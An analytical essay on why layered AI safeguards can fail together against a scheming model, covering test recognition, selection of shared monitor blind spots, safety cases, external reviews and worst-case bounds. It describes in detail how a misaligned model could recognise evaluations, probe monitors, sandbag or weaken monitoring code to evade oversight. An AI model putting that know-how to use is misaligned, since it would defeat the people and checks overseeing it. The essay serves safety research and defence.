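A model that misbehaved in 1% of real situations and recognised 99% of trials would have about a 74% chance of passing every trial. The developer can't tell from that result which row of the table applies. Running ten times as many trials divides the limit by ten in the middle rows but doesn't change it in the last row.

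The problem can arise even without recognition. The trials might contain no shared blind spots, or no opportunity that a patient schemer would think worth taking. In either case, a model could pass all 3,000 without having to hide anything and still act later.

### Five passed tests

Developers usually have several kinds of test, and a model that passes all of them looks safer than one that passes only one. How much safer depends on whether a schemer that passes one test is likely to pass the rest.

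Suppose that a developer starts with a 5% belief that a model is a schemer and gives it five tests of inclination, which it passes by behaving well. An honest model passes each test 99% of the time, and a schemer 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, and an honest model with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with five passes is a schemer is:

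(0.05 × 0.00032) / (0.05 × 0.00032 + 0.95 × 0.951) ≈ 0.002%

That is about one in 56,000, which would satisfy almost anyone.

Now suppose that 30% of schemers recognise every test and behave well throughout, while the other 70% pass each test 20% of the time as before. A schemer's chance of passing all five is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.00032, or just over 30%. The same calculation gives:

(0.05 × 0.3002) / (0.05 × 0.3002 + 0.95 × 0.951) ≈ 1.6%

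The chance is about 900 times higher than under independence, and only a third of what the developer believed before running any tests. Almost all the schemers that fail have failed by the third test, and those that remain pass everything:

| Tests passed | Chance of a schemer, if tests are independent | Chance if 30% of schemers recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
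| 2 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 1.6% |
| 10 | Less than one in 100 million | 1.7% |

The slight rise in the last row is real. An honest model occasionally fails by accident, while a schemer that recognises every test never fails, so a very long run of passes becomes weak evidence that the model is scheming.

Five tests can be worth no more than one even if schemers as a group pass any single test only 20% of the time. If one schemer in five recognises every test and the other four always fail, the chance that a model is scheming is 1.1% after five passes, the same as after one. This answers a possible objection that the comparison is unfair because the group's pass rate on any single test is 44% in the second case instead of 20%.

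A schemer could most easily recognise all five tests if they shared a giveaway. The eleven situational awareness challenges all simulate the same simple deployment, and any test that used the simulated email system would contain the same clue, its wrong timestamps. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested might read the name. If the agent named all its test files this way, every test it built would have the same giveaway.

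The same argument applies to the research that interprets the tests. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the conclusion that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers count as independent evidence, the conclusion looks very secure. But if all ten rest on one theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they fail together. The dependence can also appear suddenly, when a new model gains an ability that all the papers assumed it lacked.

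The 30% is invented, and no published test measures the true figure. It also matters more than the number of tests. If the developer in the example added five more tests of the old kind and the model passed them all, the chance that it is a schemer would stay at 1.6%. If the developer instead added one test that no schemer recognised, and that schemers passed 20% of the time, a pass would cut the chance to about 0.3%.

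## Listing the mechanisms of joint failure one by one

Tests may leave a developer unsure whether a model schemes. The developer can instead make an enumeration argument, which lists the mechanisms that could make the safeguards fail together, but its success depends largely on the mechanisms nobody listed.

### The sum and the remainder

Let M₁ to Mₖ be the mechanisms on the developer's list. Every joint miss happens through at least one of them or through something that isn't on the list. Therefore:

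P(joint miss) ≤ P(joint miss through M₁) + … + P(joint miss through Mₖ) + P(joint miss through anything unlisted)

The sum can exceed the true chance of joint failure because it counts a miss twice when two mechanisms contribute to it. The inequality doesn't assume independence, and it holds for scheming models as well as random faults. The sum also needs a term for coincidences, which the product rule can supply for random faults.

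The last term can be small for random faults, and engineers can often show that it is. If a mechanism often causes failures, someone investigates them and adds it to the list, so the mechanisms still missing tend to be rare. Suppose a plant has called on its two shutdown channels 30,000 times, and engineers have traced every joint failure to a listed mechanism. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that unlisted mechanisms cause a joint failure less than once in 10,000 demands, as long as future demands resemble past ones.

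The same record is much weaker evidence about a model that chooses when to act. An unlisted blind spot may have caused no joint misses only because the model hasn't used it yet. Once the developer has blocked every listed mechanism, the unlisted ones are the only ones left. The inequality is still true, but its terms now depend on g(x), the situations in which the model acts, instead of f(x), the situations that arise. An unlisted term of one in 10,000 under f(x) can be as high as 1 under g(x).

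### Closing one route

Suppose two monitors share 100 blind spots among 10,000 situations. Sixty exist because both monitors learned from the same data, 30 because both run on a server that is sometimes overloaded, eight because the model can persuade both monitors, and two because of something nobody has thought of.

The developer removes the listed causes one at a time, starting with the commonest. The table gives the share of harmful acts that get past both monitors for three models. One acts at random, one selects perfectly, and one selects imperfectly, flagging 90% of shared blind spots and 0.1% of other situations:

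| Causes removed | Shared blind spots left | Random | Imperfect selection | Perfect selection | Perfect selector's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% | 90% | 100% | 100 situations |
| Shared data | 40 | 0.4% | 78% | 100% | 250 situations |
| Shared data and server | 10 | 0.1% | 47% | 100% | 1,000 situations |
| All three listed causes | 2 | 0.02% | 15% | 100% | 5,000 situations |

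Removing the most common cause prevents 60% of random joint misses. The perfect selector then switches to times when the server is overloaded. As further causes are removed, it moves on to situations where it can persuade the monitors, and finally to the two blind spots that nobody listed. By then random joint misses have fallen by a factor of 50, but the perfect selector still succeeds every time.

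Closing the other routes still helps, because a model that recognises blind spots imperfectly now fails more than five times for every success. This assumes that the last two blind spots are no easier to recognise than the others. If the model can pick those two out without error, closing the other routes only delays it, and the delay is less than a second for a developer whose models handle a billion situations a day.

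A developer guarding against random faults should start with the most common cause, but against a scheming model it may be better to start with the cause that the model could most easily recognise. For example, slow replies might reveal that a server is overloaded, while a gap in two monitors' training data leaves no such sign.

*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of layered defences, accepts that a powerful misaligned system might break all of them at once. It argues that this won't happen in practice because the system won't know exactly which defences its developers use. That is a good reason to expect imperfect selection, but an imperfect selector can still succeed often, as the first rows of the table show.

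### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai drew up one of the few systematic lists of shared failures in AI safety. They considered seven techniques for making models safe:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the outputs they prefer.
- **RLAIF**: an AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
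- **Debate**: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result.

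They then asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost**: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.
- **Capability**: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception**: models tend, from early in training, to pretend to share human goals. Dung and Mai call this deceptive alignment, and it is close to scheming.
- **Collusion**: AIs work together to defeat the technique.
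- **Emergent misalignment**: narrow training, for instance on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation**: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation**: what a model learns in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In their results, "fails" means that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition:

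| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
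| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five failure modes, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining those two.

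Dung and Mai's table and text appear inconsistent about iterated amplification. The table lists it as holding against deception and collusion, but in the paragraph on the technique they warn that its AIs may be prone to both. The discussion that follows is inconsistent too. They first group iterated amplification with Scientist AI as avoiding the failure modes of the cheap techniques, which include deception, but then warn that deception may defeat every technique except debate and Scientist AI. These inconsistencies remain in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. Until Dung and Mai resolve them, "unclear" would be a safer entry for iterated amplification in both columns.

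The table contains no probabilities, so it can't supply the terms of the sum. It also puts no limit on unlisted mechanisms. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and their list of failure modes as incomplete.

### Deception as one column among seven

It makes sense to give deception a single column because, like the other conditions, it may or may not hold, and the column shows which techniques it would defeat. A list that dealt only with deception would also miss the many ways an honest model can do harm.

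Safety engineers might classify it in much the same way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, urge AI developers to learn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their example safety argument treats deceptive alignment and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as two hazardous events, each with its own controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after these controls or spend more on reducing it. As an example of risk reduction, they cite a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

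That last figure shows the weakness of the approach. If it is an average over test scenarios, the person accepting the risk can't use it to determine how often the model would scheme in situations the model chooses.

A deceptive model could also exploit the conditions in the other columns. For example, it might be able to trick representation engineering, and in a debate it would have a motive to collude with the other debater. If it did both, both techniques would fail. The table lists deception and collusion as separate conditions, and neither defeats both techniques on its own. Only dangerous generalisation does, so a developer who had solved generalisation might consider the pair safe.

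A developer facing a deceptive model should therefore read the table by row and check whether each technique fails under any condition the model could exploit. Suppose those conditions are deception, collusion and the difficulty of evaluation. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate and representation engineering each fail under at least one. Scientist AI is marked "unclear" for collusion. Only iterated amplification holds under all three, but two of those entries are the ones that Dung and Mai's text contradicts. If the text is right, no technique in the table is clearly safe from a deceptive model.

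Reading by row is pessimistic because it assumes that the model can exploit every weakness open to it. A model that hides its aims well may be bad at coordinating with another. Still, models with and without hidden aims call for different calculations. The other six columns are conditions that arise with some probability if the model has no hidden aim, but at least some of them are options it can choose from if it schemes. Balesni and colleagues already separate the chance that a model schemes from the chance of harm if it does, and a developer could use a separate table for each case.

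### Subsystems first, interactions second

*Safety Cases* suggests modelling the search for mechanisms on engineering methods that go through a system's possible failures and their effects. The developer describes everything to be deployed, including the AI models, other software and people. The developer then specifies the unacceptable outcomes and justifies any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the model's weights. Next, the developer divides the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with the watchdog model that monitors it.

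The developer first looks for ways in which each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and argues that each is unlikely. It would be wrong to treat repeated attempts as separate gambles, because developers react to the ones they catch. *Safety Cases* considers a developer who withdraws every AI system after the first caught attempt. Harm then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before one is caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and is caught with probability c, independently of the others, and the model keeps trying, then:

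P(success before being caught) = s / (s + c)

For example, if 2% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 38%, and the other 60% fail unnoticed, the chance that the model succeeds before it is caught is 2/40, or 5%. *Safety Cases* points out that attempts aren't really independent, since a model can learn from a failure nobody noticed. It suggests giving the model practice attempts before measuring its success rate. For a selecting model, the success rate s and the catch rate c should also be measured in the situations it would choose.

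Second, the developer considers interactions between subsystems, listing strategies that are easier for many AI systems than for one. For example, the systems might all attack at once to overwhelm the controls, threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids, or pool their intelligence. The developer then estimates, for instance by monitoring how much the systems communicate, whether they could carry out these strategies. Finally, the developer lists whatever could make many systems misbehave together, such as a jailbreak that spreads from one to the next, and rules out each cause. *Safety Cases* describes its list of strategies as not comprehensive.

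This order keeps the work manageable, because testing one agent is much easier than testing a thousand that might coordinate. But both stages can miss a blind spot that two safeguards share. Suppose a watchdog and a later audit both overlook a certain kind of code change. If the developer has put the audit in a different subsystem, the two safeguards will be tested separately in the first stage. The second stage is meant to find AI systems that act together, so it will miss a single agent whose act neither safeguard catches. To find the gap, the developer would have to put every safeguard meant to catch the same act in the same subsystem.

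An enumeration argument can also depend on several lists at once. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be capable of sabotage. The sketches address three threats: sabotaging an organisation's work, hiding behaviour until deployment, and undermining oversight. In one sketch, researchers list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and look for corresponding patterns inside the model. If the most worrying patterns become active, the system ends the session. The researchers check the method on three deliberately misaligned models, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI.

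This argument depends on the lists of threats, concepts and misaligned models all being complete enough. By the same inequality, a developer who is 90% sure of each list could face up to a 30% chance that at least one has a gap. Choosing the most plausible forms of malign AI is also a weak test of the method if the model that gets through is likely to be unusual. The sketch partly compensates with an exercise in which a red team and a blue team test the procedures as a whole. The sketch's evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic's post concludes that none of the three sketches fully deals with sabotage.

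### What outside reviewers found missing

Outsiders can check how much the list leaves out when a safety case is published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports on such a check of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months.

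The safety case considered three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers found no argument that this list was complete and no sign of a recognised method for identifying hazards. The argument's steps also lacked supporting claims that their parts covered everything and didn't interact. The company's wider safety framework had a similar gap. It dealt with misuse and misalignment separately, so neither category covered a combination of the two, such as a criminal using a model that has its own aims.

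The safety case also relied on human reviewers and monitors but gave no operational evidence of how well they work. The external team listed ways they could fail, including tired reviewers, slow approvals and monitors with blind spots under adversarial pressure. The team added common-mode failure to the list because DeepMind had not shown that the layers of protection were independent. It asked for evidence that the layers were independent and evidence of how they perform in realistic adversarial settings. Against a model that selects its attacks, the evidence of adversarial performance is more useful, since independent layers can still share blind spots.

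The reviewers also described a common cause that could affect many safeguards at once. They said Google uses Gemini models to write and review code, including code for safety-critical systems such as monitoring. A misaligned model could make small changes that weaken monitors, logs and evaluations, and a more capable successor could later exploit the gaps. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. A list that covers only what the current model could do by itself could easily omit this mechanism.

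Two incidents in which nobody was hiding anything are counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

The reviewers searched for gaps in several ways:

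- Each of them read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before any discussion, so that they didn't all follow the same line of thought.
- They built a model of the deployed system with eleven components. DeepMind's tests had covered only one of these, the language model itself.
- They brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
- Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for objections to every claim in it, and then criticised each other's work.
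- They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.

At the end, they returned to their first notes and found a few significant points that the structured review had never developed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A systematic search can therefore leave out points that an informal reading has already found.

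Some of the missing material may exist inside Google DeepMind. The reviewers had limited contact with the company and couldn't tell whether the safety case had supported a real deployment decision or was exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They showed that nobody had published evidence that the layers of protection are independent, but they didn't show that the layers are dependent.

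### What lists are good for

Listing mechanisms uncovers real shared causes of failure. Many AI-written programs for Knight and Leveson's anti-missile problem drew the wrong circle around three points, and anyone can test for that error. Ghanem cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it, which gives developers a specific reason to choose a judge that differs from the model being judged.

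A list of these mechanisms can also help researchers set priorities. Dung and Mai found that generalisation defeats six of their seven techniques, and they call it one of the most pressing research areas in AI safety. They would often prioritise a technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

Critics can add to a list of mechanisms, as the external reviewers did, but they have much less to work with if a developer says only that its safeguards are "diverse". Feakins and colleagues recommend the hazard log, an engineer's running record of hazards and what the organisation is doing about each. They want a safety case to cover a system's whole life, from early development to retirement. They also complain that AI developers tend to call a model safe because they found no problems at deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe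 because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. Removing a mechanism by design does give stronger assurance than failing to find it. If two monitors run on separate servers, a model can't exploit the failure of a shared server, however well it times its actions.

Researchers can measure some joint failures without being able to identify the mechanism to list. Yang describes a study of a seven-layer jailbreak defence in which the researchers tried to find out which layers were still linked after accounting for attack difficulty. The answer depended on how they labelled the data, so they gave up on naming a mechanism. A developer in that position would know that the safeguards share a weakness but not which mechanism to list.

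### What could show that a list is complete

A developer can make a list complete by logic alone. For example, every harmful act either passes through the software that gives a model access to its tools or does not. But the developer then needs an argument that covers everything in each category, including any unknown mechanisms. The same is true of a list of which safeguards may fail together, although such a list need not name any causes.

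Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many mechanisms both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 mechanisms and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's mechanisms. If that reviewer also found half of all the mechanisms, the total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. But it assumes that the two searches are independent and that every mechanism is equally easy to find. Reviewers can share blind spots for the same reason that safeguards do, and if some mechanisms are hard for everyone to find, both reviewers will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

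*Safety Cases* sets a more realistic standard. It accepts that red teams, the people who play the attacker, "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so it asks the developer to show that the red team is competitive with the model at finding ways to cause harm. This standard is closer to what matters, because an unlisted blind spot is dangerous only if the model can find it or stumbles into it. The red team has advantages such as private knowledge of the safeguards, more chances to refine its attacks, and help from other AIs. *Safety Cases* doubts that developers could still make this argument for a model whose work people can't reliably check.

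A developer could test the claim by planting 20 shared blind spots and seeing how many the red team finds. If it finds 18, it is probably good at finding blind spots of that kind. The developer could then give the model the same task. If the model finds the two that the red team missed, the red team isn't competitive enough. If the model finds fewer than the red team, it may be less able or may be underperforming on purpose. The test can't show how well either would find blind spots that nobody has thought of, because somebody had to think of each one planted.

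*Safety Cases* also recommends that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read beside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but the external reviewers' counter-cases suggest that a hostile search can still help.

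Whatever method the developer uses, some doubt will remain about whether the list is complete, and the risk from unlisted mechanisms can easily exceed the risk from listed ones. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a list is complete, and thinks a scheming model would have an even chance of finding and using a gap if there were one. For such a model, the probability of joint failure through an unlisted mechanism is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If the listed mechanisms add 0.1%, the total is at most 5.1%. Making the listed mechanisms a thousand times less likely would lower the total only to about 5.0%.

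## Bounds that hold whatever the adversary chooses

A developer who can't rule out unlisted mechanisms may still be able to limit the chance of a joint miss in whichever situation the model picks. Such a limit is a worst-case bound. The simplest one doesn't need independence. A joint miss requires a miss by each safeguard, so in any situation x:

P(both miss in x) ≤ min(θ_A(x), θ_B(x))

If, in every situation, at least one safeguard missed no more than 1% of the time, the model could not choose a situation that gave it more than a 1% chance per act of evading them all. Nobody can test every situation, so a developer needs another reason to believe that this condition holds. The reason could concern the types of attack, which safeguards can fail together, what the model can recognise, or how much work an attack would require.

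### The worst type instead of the average

Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring intrusion detectors separately on each type of attack. They also give a bound that holds even if the two detectors' misses are correlated within a type:

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i) × min(A's miss rate for type i, B's miss rate for type i)

They offer it as a way to show that a pair is better than either detector alone. It still depends on the expected mix of attacks, which attackers control. If the model can choose the type, the weights no longer apply, and the developer has to use the type with the highest minimum. An invented example has three types:

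| Type of act | Share | A misses | B misses | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Occasional | 9% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Rare | 1% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

With the expected mix, the bound is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1.6%. That is lower than the 3.2% for A alone and the 9.8% for B alone. If the model attempts only the rare type, the bound is 50%.

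Which repair is better depends on whether the aim is to lower the average bound or the figure for the worst type. Cutting A's miss rate on common acts from 1% to 0.1% halves the average bound to about 0.8% but leaves the worst type at 50%. Cutting its miss rate on rare acts from 50% to 5% lowers the average bound only to 1.1% but lowers the worst type to 5%. Littlewood and Strigini call the second approach tailored diversity, in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. It requires knowing where the other layers are weak, and they say that teams who write several versions of a program rarely attempt it.

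### Selection inside a type

The 50% figure isn't yet a true worst-case bound, because each miss rate is an average over the situations in its type. Suppose the rare type has two equally common halves. A and B could have the same average rates in very different ways:

| | A misses (first half / second half) | B misses (first half / second half) | Smaller rate in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on opposite halves | 10% / 90% | 100% / 20% | 10% / 20% |
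| Weak on the same half | 90% / 10% | 100% / 20% | 90% / 10% |

If A and B are weak on opposite halves, splitting the type lowers the bound from 50% to 20%. If they are weak on the same half, a model that can tell the halves apart will get past both safeguards 90% of the time.

The same problem could exist within the common type. Suppose that, of 9,000 common situations, A always misses in 90 and B always misses in 900, including all of A's 90. The lower of the two miss rates in the table would still be 1%, but a model that acted only in those 90 situations would succeed every time.

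The bound by type therefore assumes that each rate holds for the hardest situation in its type. If only one safeguard meets this condition, the developer can still get a bound by using that safeguard's rate alone. For example, if B misses 10% of the time in every common situation but A's rate varies, the bound for common acts is 10% rather than 1%.

Testing can hardly establish a bound that holds in every situation an adversary might choose. To be 95% confident that a safeguard misses no more than 1% of the time in one situation, a developer needs about 300 trials there without a miss. For 10,000 situations that is about three million trials, and more if the developer wants the same confidence about all of them at once. Design can sometimes do better. A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection has the same miss rate for all of them, and auditing acts at random gives each act the same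 chance of an audit.

The types must also cover everything the model could do. The developer can add a type called "other", like the remainder in the sum over listed mechanisms, but without evidence about that type, its only safe bound is 100%.

### Lists of safeguards that may fail together

Researchers in distributed computing can deal with adversaries without assigning them probabilities. They design systems that keep copies of data on several servers, some of which may behave in any way, including sending false answers. They usually assume a limit on the number of faulty servers, such as one in a group of five. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, generalised this limit to a list of sets of servers, where at least one set contains all the faulty servers. The list can reflect that an attacker is more likely to capture two servers in the same building, or break into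 two that run the same software.

Hirt and Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000) develops the same idea for cryptographic protocols that let people who distrust each other compute a result together. The adversary may corrupt everyone in any one set on a given list.

For three safeguards, such a list might contain {A, B} and {C}, meaning that an adversary can defeat A and B together, or C alone, but never all three. A and B might be monitors trained on the same data, while C is a fixed rule. At least one safeguard always works, so if any single alarm stops the act, a joint miss is impossible. The developer doesn't need to know any miss rates, and the result holds however well the model knows the safeguards.

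The guarantee depends on the list being complete. Malkhi and Reiter say their list "represents an assumption". An error in a miss rate might shift an estimate slightly, but wrongly leaving {A, B, C} off the list voids the guarantee. A set belongs on the list if there is even one situation in which all its members would miss. The two independent safeguards with 100 shared blind spots among 10,000 situations would therefore have to be listed as {A, B}, and the list would then guarantee nothing.

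Leaving {A, B, C} off the list thus amounts to claiming that the three safeguards have no shared blind spot, which is what the developer wanted to show. But the list does make the task smaller, because the developer only has to show that C catches whatever gets past both A and B, not that A and B differ from each other.

The purpose of the safeguards also matters. If A and B approve an act and C objects, the list allows two explanations: the model has fooled A and B, or something has made C raise a false alarm. A developer who stops the act on any alarm doesn't need to know which, but must accept false alarms. Protocols that must produce the right answer need stricter conditions. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer report in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* that if the adversary can fully control the people it corrupts, perfect security is possible only when no three listed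 sets together include everyone. If everyone can broadcast messages and a negligible chance of error is acceptable, it is enough that no two listed sets together include everyone. The list of {A, B} and {C} fails both conditions.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applied such lists to AI monitors that approve payments and found that wrong approvals followed the evidence sources the monitors shared. However, the twelve language-model monitors in the main test did not meet the condition for a rule that works in the worst case.

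Records of past flaws can help a developer decide which sets to list. In *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance*, Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues (2008) collected more than 2,000 flaws reported in seven operating systems between 1999 and 2007. FreeBSD and OpenBSD, which have a common ancestor, shared 45 flaws, while Linux and MacOS shared none. Bessani and colleagues suggest that running two dissimilar systems side by side could make intrusions that succeed against both at least ten times rarer than successful intrusions against a single system.

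That average is useful, but 19 of the 21 possible pairs shared at least one flaw, and a worst-case list would have to include all 19. Even for Linux and MacOS, Bessani and colleagues' upper confidence limit would allow about two of the 437 Linux flaws to affect both. The data also count only reported flaws, so an attacker who has found an unreported one could defeat a pair that looks safe in the database.

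### What the model is unable to do

A model that can't recognise shared blind spots can't select them. *Safety Cases* calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument and gives the example of a robber who won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. If the argument holds, the model is in effect acting at random, so the joint miss rate measured on random situations applies.

The model's imperfect ability to recognize shared blind spots also limits its success. Its odds of success are proportional to q/w, where q is the rate at which it flags shared blind spots and w is the rate at which it wrongly flags other situations. A third independent safeguard that misses 10% of the time divides those odds by about ten, so a tenfold rise in q/w cancels its benefit. If, hypothetically, q/w doubled every six months, the benefit would be gone in about 20 months.

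Inability claims can expire quickly, though nobody knows the real rate. Google DeepMind's models went from inconsistent to nearly perfect on three awareness challenges within about three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises the company's argument partly for this reason. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer is working to build some of the abilities the safety case says the model lacks. The reviewers want any such case to justify how long it stays valid and to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. The company's practice was to assume that if one model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests would too.

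Evidence that a model lacks an ability can be weak even on the day of the test. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the particular tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, where it might have other tools and more accumulated context.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments but that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends this prediction to arguments that restrictions and monitoring will contain a model, because developers will struggle to show that a red team can match a model comparable to human experts. It concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue that the model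 wouldn't attack even if it could. That may be the right argument to make, but it doesn't bound joint misses, because it doesn't establish how well the safeguards would work against a model that did attack.

An inability claim is therefore best limited to one model with one set of tools, and retested whenever either changes. It also has two gaps even if the model never improves. A person who knows about a shared blind spot could tell the model where it is. Training that removes whatever harmful habits the safeguards catch can leave only those in the blind spots, even if the model doesn't recognise the blind spots.

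### How much work an attack takes

An adversary who could eventually get past the safeguards may lack the time or resources to do so. Gashi and colleagues worked out what diversity adds in this situation, using the example of an industrial motor controller. Three cables carry copies of the same encrypted signals, and the system follows the majority, so an attacker must forge messages on two cables to take control. The keys are built into the hardware and never change, so the attacker can record some messages and then try one key after another, for years if necessary.

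Let τ be the number of keys the attacker can try, divided by the number of possible keys. If the three cables share one key, the chance of success is τ. If each has its own key, the attacker does best to find one cable's key before starting on another, because each wrong key ruled out on a cable makes the next try there more likely to succeed. The chance of finding two keys is then about τ²/2, for τ up to 1.

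Two independent faults that each had probability τ would coincide with probability τ². The attacker's chance is only half that, because effort spent on the first key is no longer available for the second. A limited budget can thus make joint success rarer than the product rule predicts. The gain depends on what chance of success the attacker wants:

| Chance of success wanted | Effort with one shared key | Effort with different keys | Increase |
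|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 times |

Using different keys is a strong defence against an attacker who would accept a small chance of success, but it only doubles the work of a determined one. Gashi and colleagues conclude that different keys add a lot to encryption that is already fairly strong and very little to weak encryption.

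The calculation assumes that finding one key doesn't help with the next. A hidden flaw in the encryption product, such as a back door, would break that assumption by opening all three cables at once, whatever their keys. The designer can guard against this by buying a different product for each cable. Suppose five products are on the market, some have a fatal flaw that only the attacker knows about, and the designer picks at random. The attacker's chance of success is then:

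| Flawed products out of five | Same product three times | Three products, attacker must defeat two | Three products, attacker must defeat all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |

For the motor controller, where the attacker needs two cables, diversity makes things worse once more than half the products are flawed. The last column applies to AI safeguards when a single alarm is enough to stop an act. In that column, diversity helps in every row, but only because some products are sound. If all five were built on the same flawed AI model, the attacker would succeed every time, however many products the developer bought.

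Gashi and colleagues also found that using different products can make leaks more likely, because an attacker who only wants to read the messages needs just one cable. If one product in five is flawed, using three different products instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 20% to 60%. A developer who gives several outside monitors access to confidential work takes a similar risk.

A scheming model would have to do much of its work by probing the safeguards to learn what they miss. Suppose this takes 100 probes for each monitor, and the developer recognises any given probe with probability 5%. The model's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, for one monitor. For two monitors it is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,000, because doubling the number of probes squares the chance. But if one trick works on both monitors, 100 probes are enough, and if the model already learned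 the trick from its training data, it doesn't need any.

A bound on effort therefore assumes that the adversary's resources are limited and that no shortcut defeats several safeguards at once. Both assumptions can weaken over time. Gashi and colleagues warn that the longer an encryption method is in use, the more likely someone is to find and publish a weakness in it. Published work on AI monitors may also end up in the training data of later models.

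### What a formal proof can exclude

A formal proof can cover every input to a system, including the ones an adversary would choose. Suppose a gate lets an AI agent pay only the accounts on an approved list. If an engineer proves that the gate's code never lets any other payment through, patience, good timing and persuasion won't help the agent. The gate's chance of a miss is then zero for every act of that type, even in the hardest case. If a rule like this covered all the rare acts in the three-type example, the worst case would fall from 50% to 2%, as long as the other rates held for their hardest situations.

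The proof doesn't cover acts that the rule allows. The agent could pay an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered, or persuade an employee to add a criminal's account to the list. The proof also doesn't cover routes around the gate, such as a second program that can send payments. The installed system may also differ from the one in the proof. Gashi and colleagues make this point about encryption. Even if nobody can break a method by trying every key, it may fail because the attacker knows how the vendor chooses the keys.

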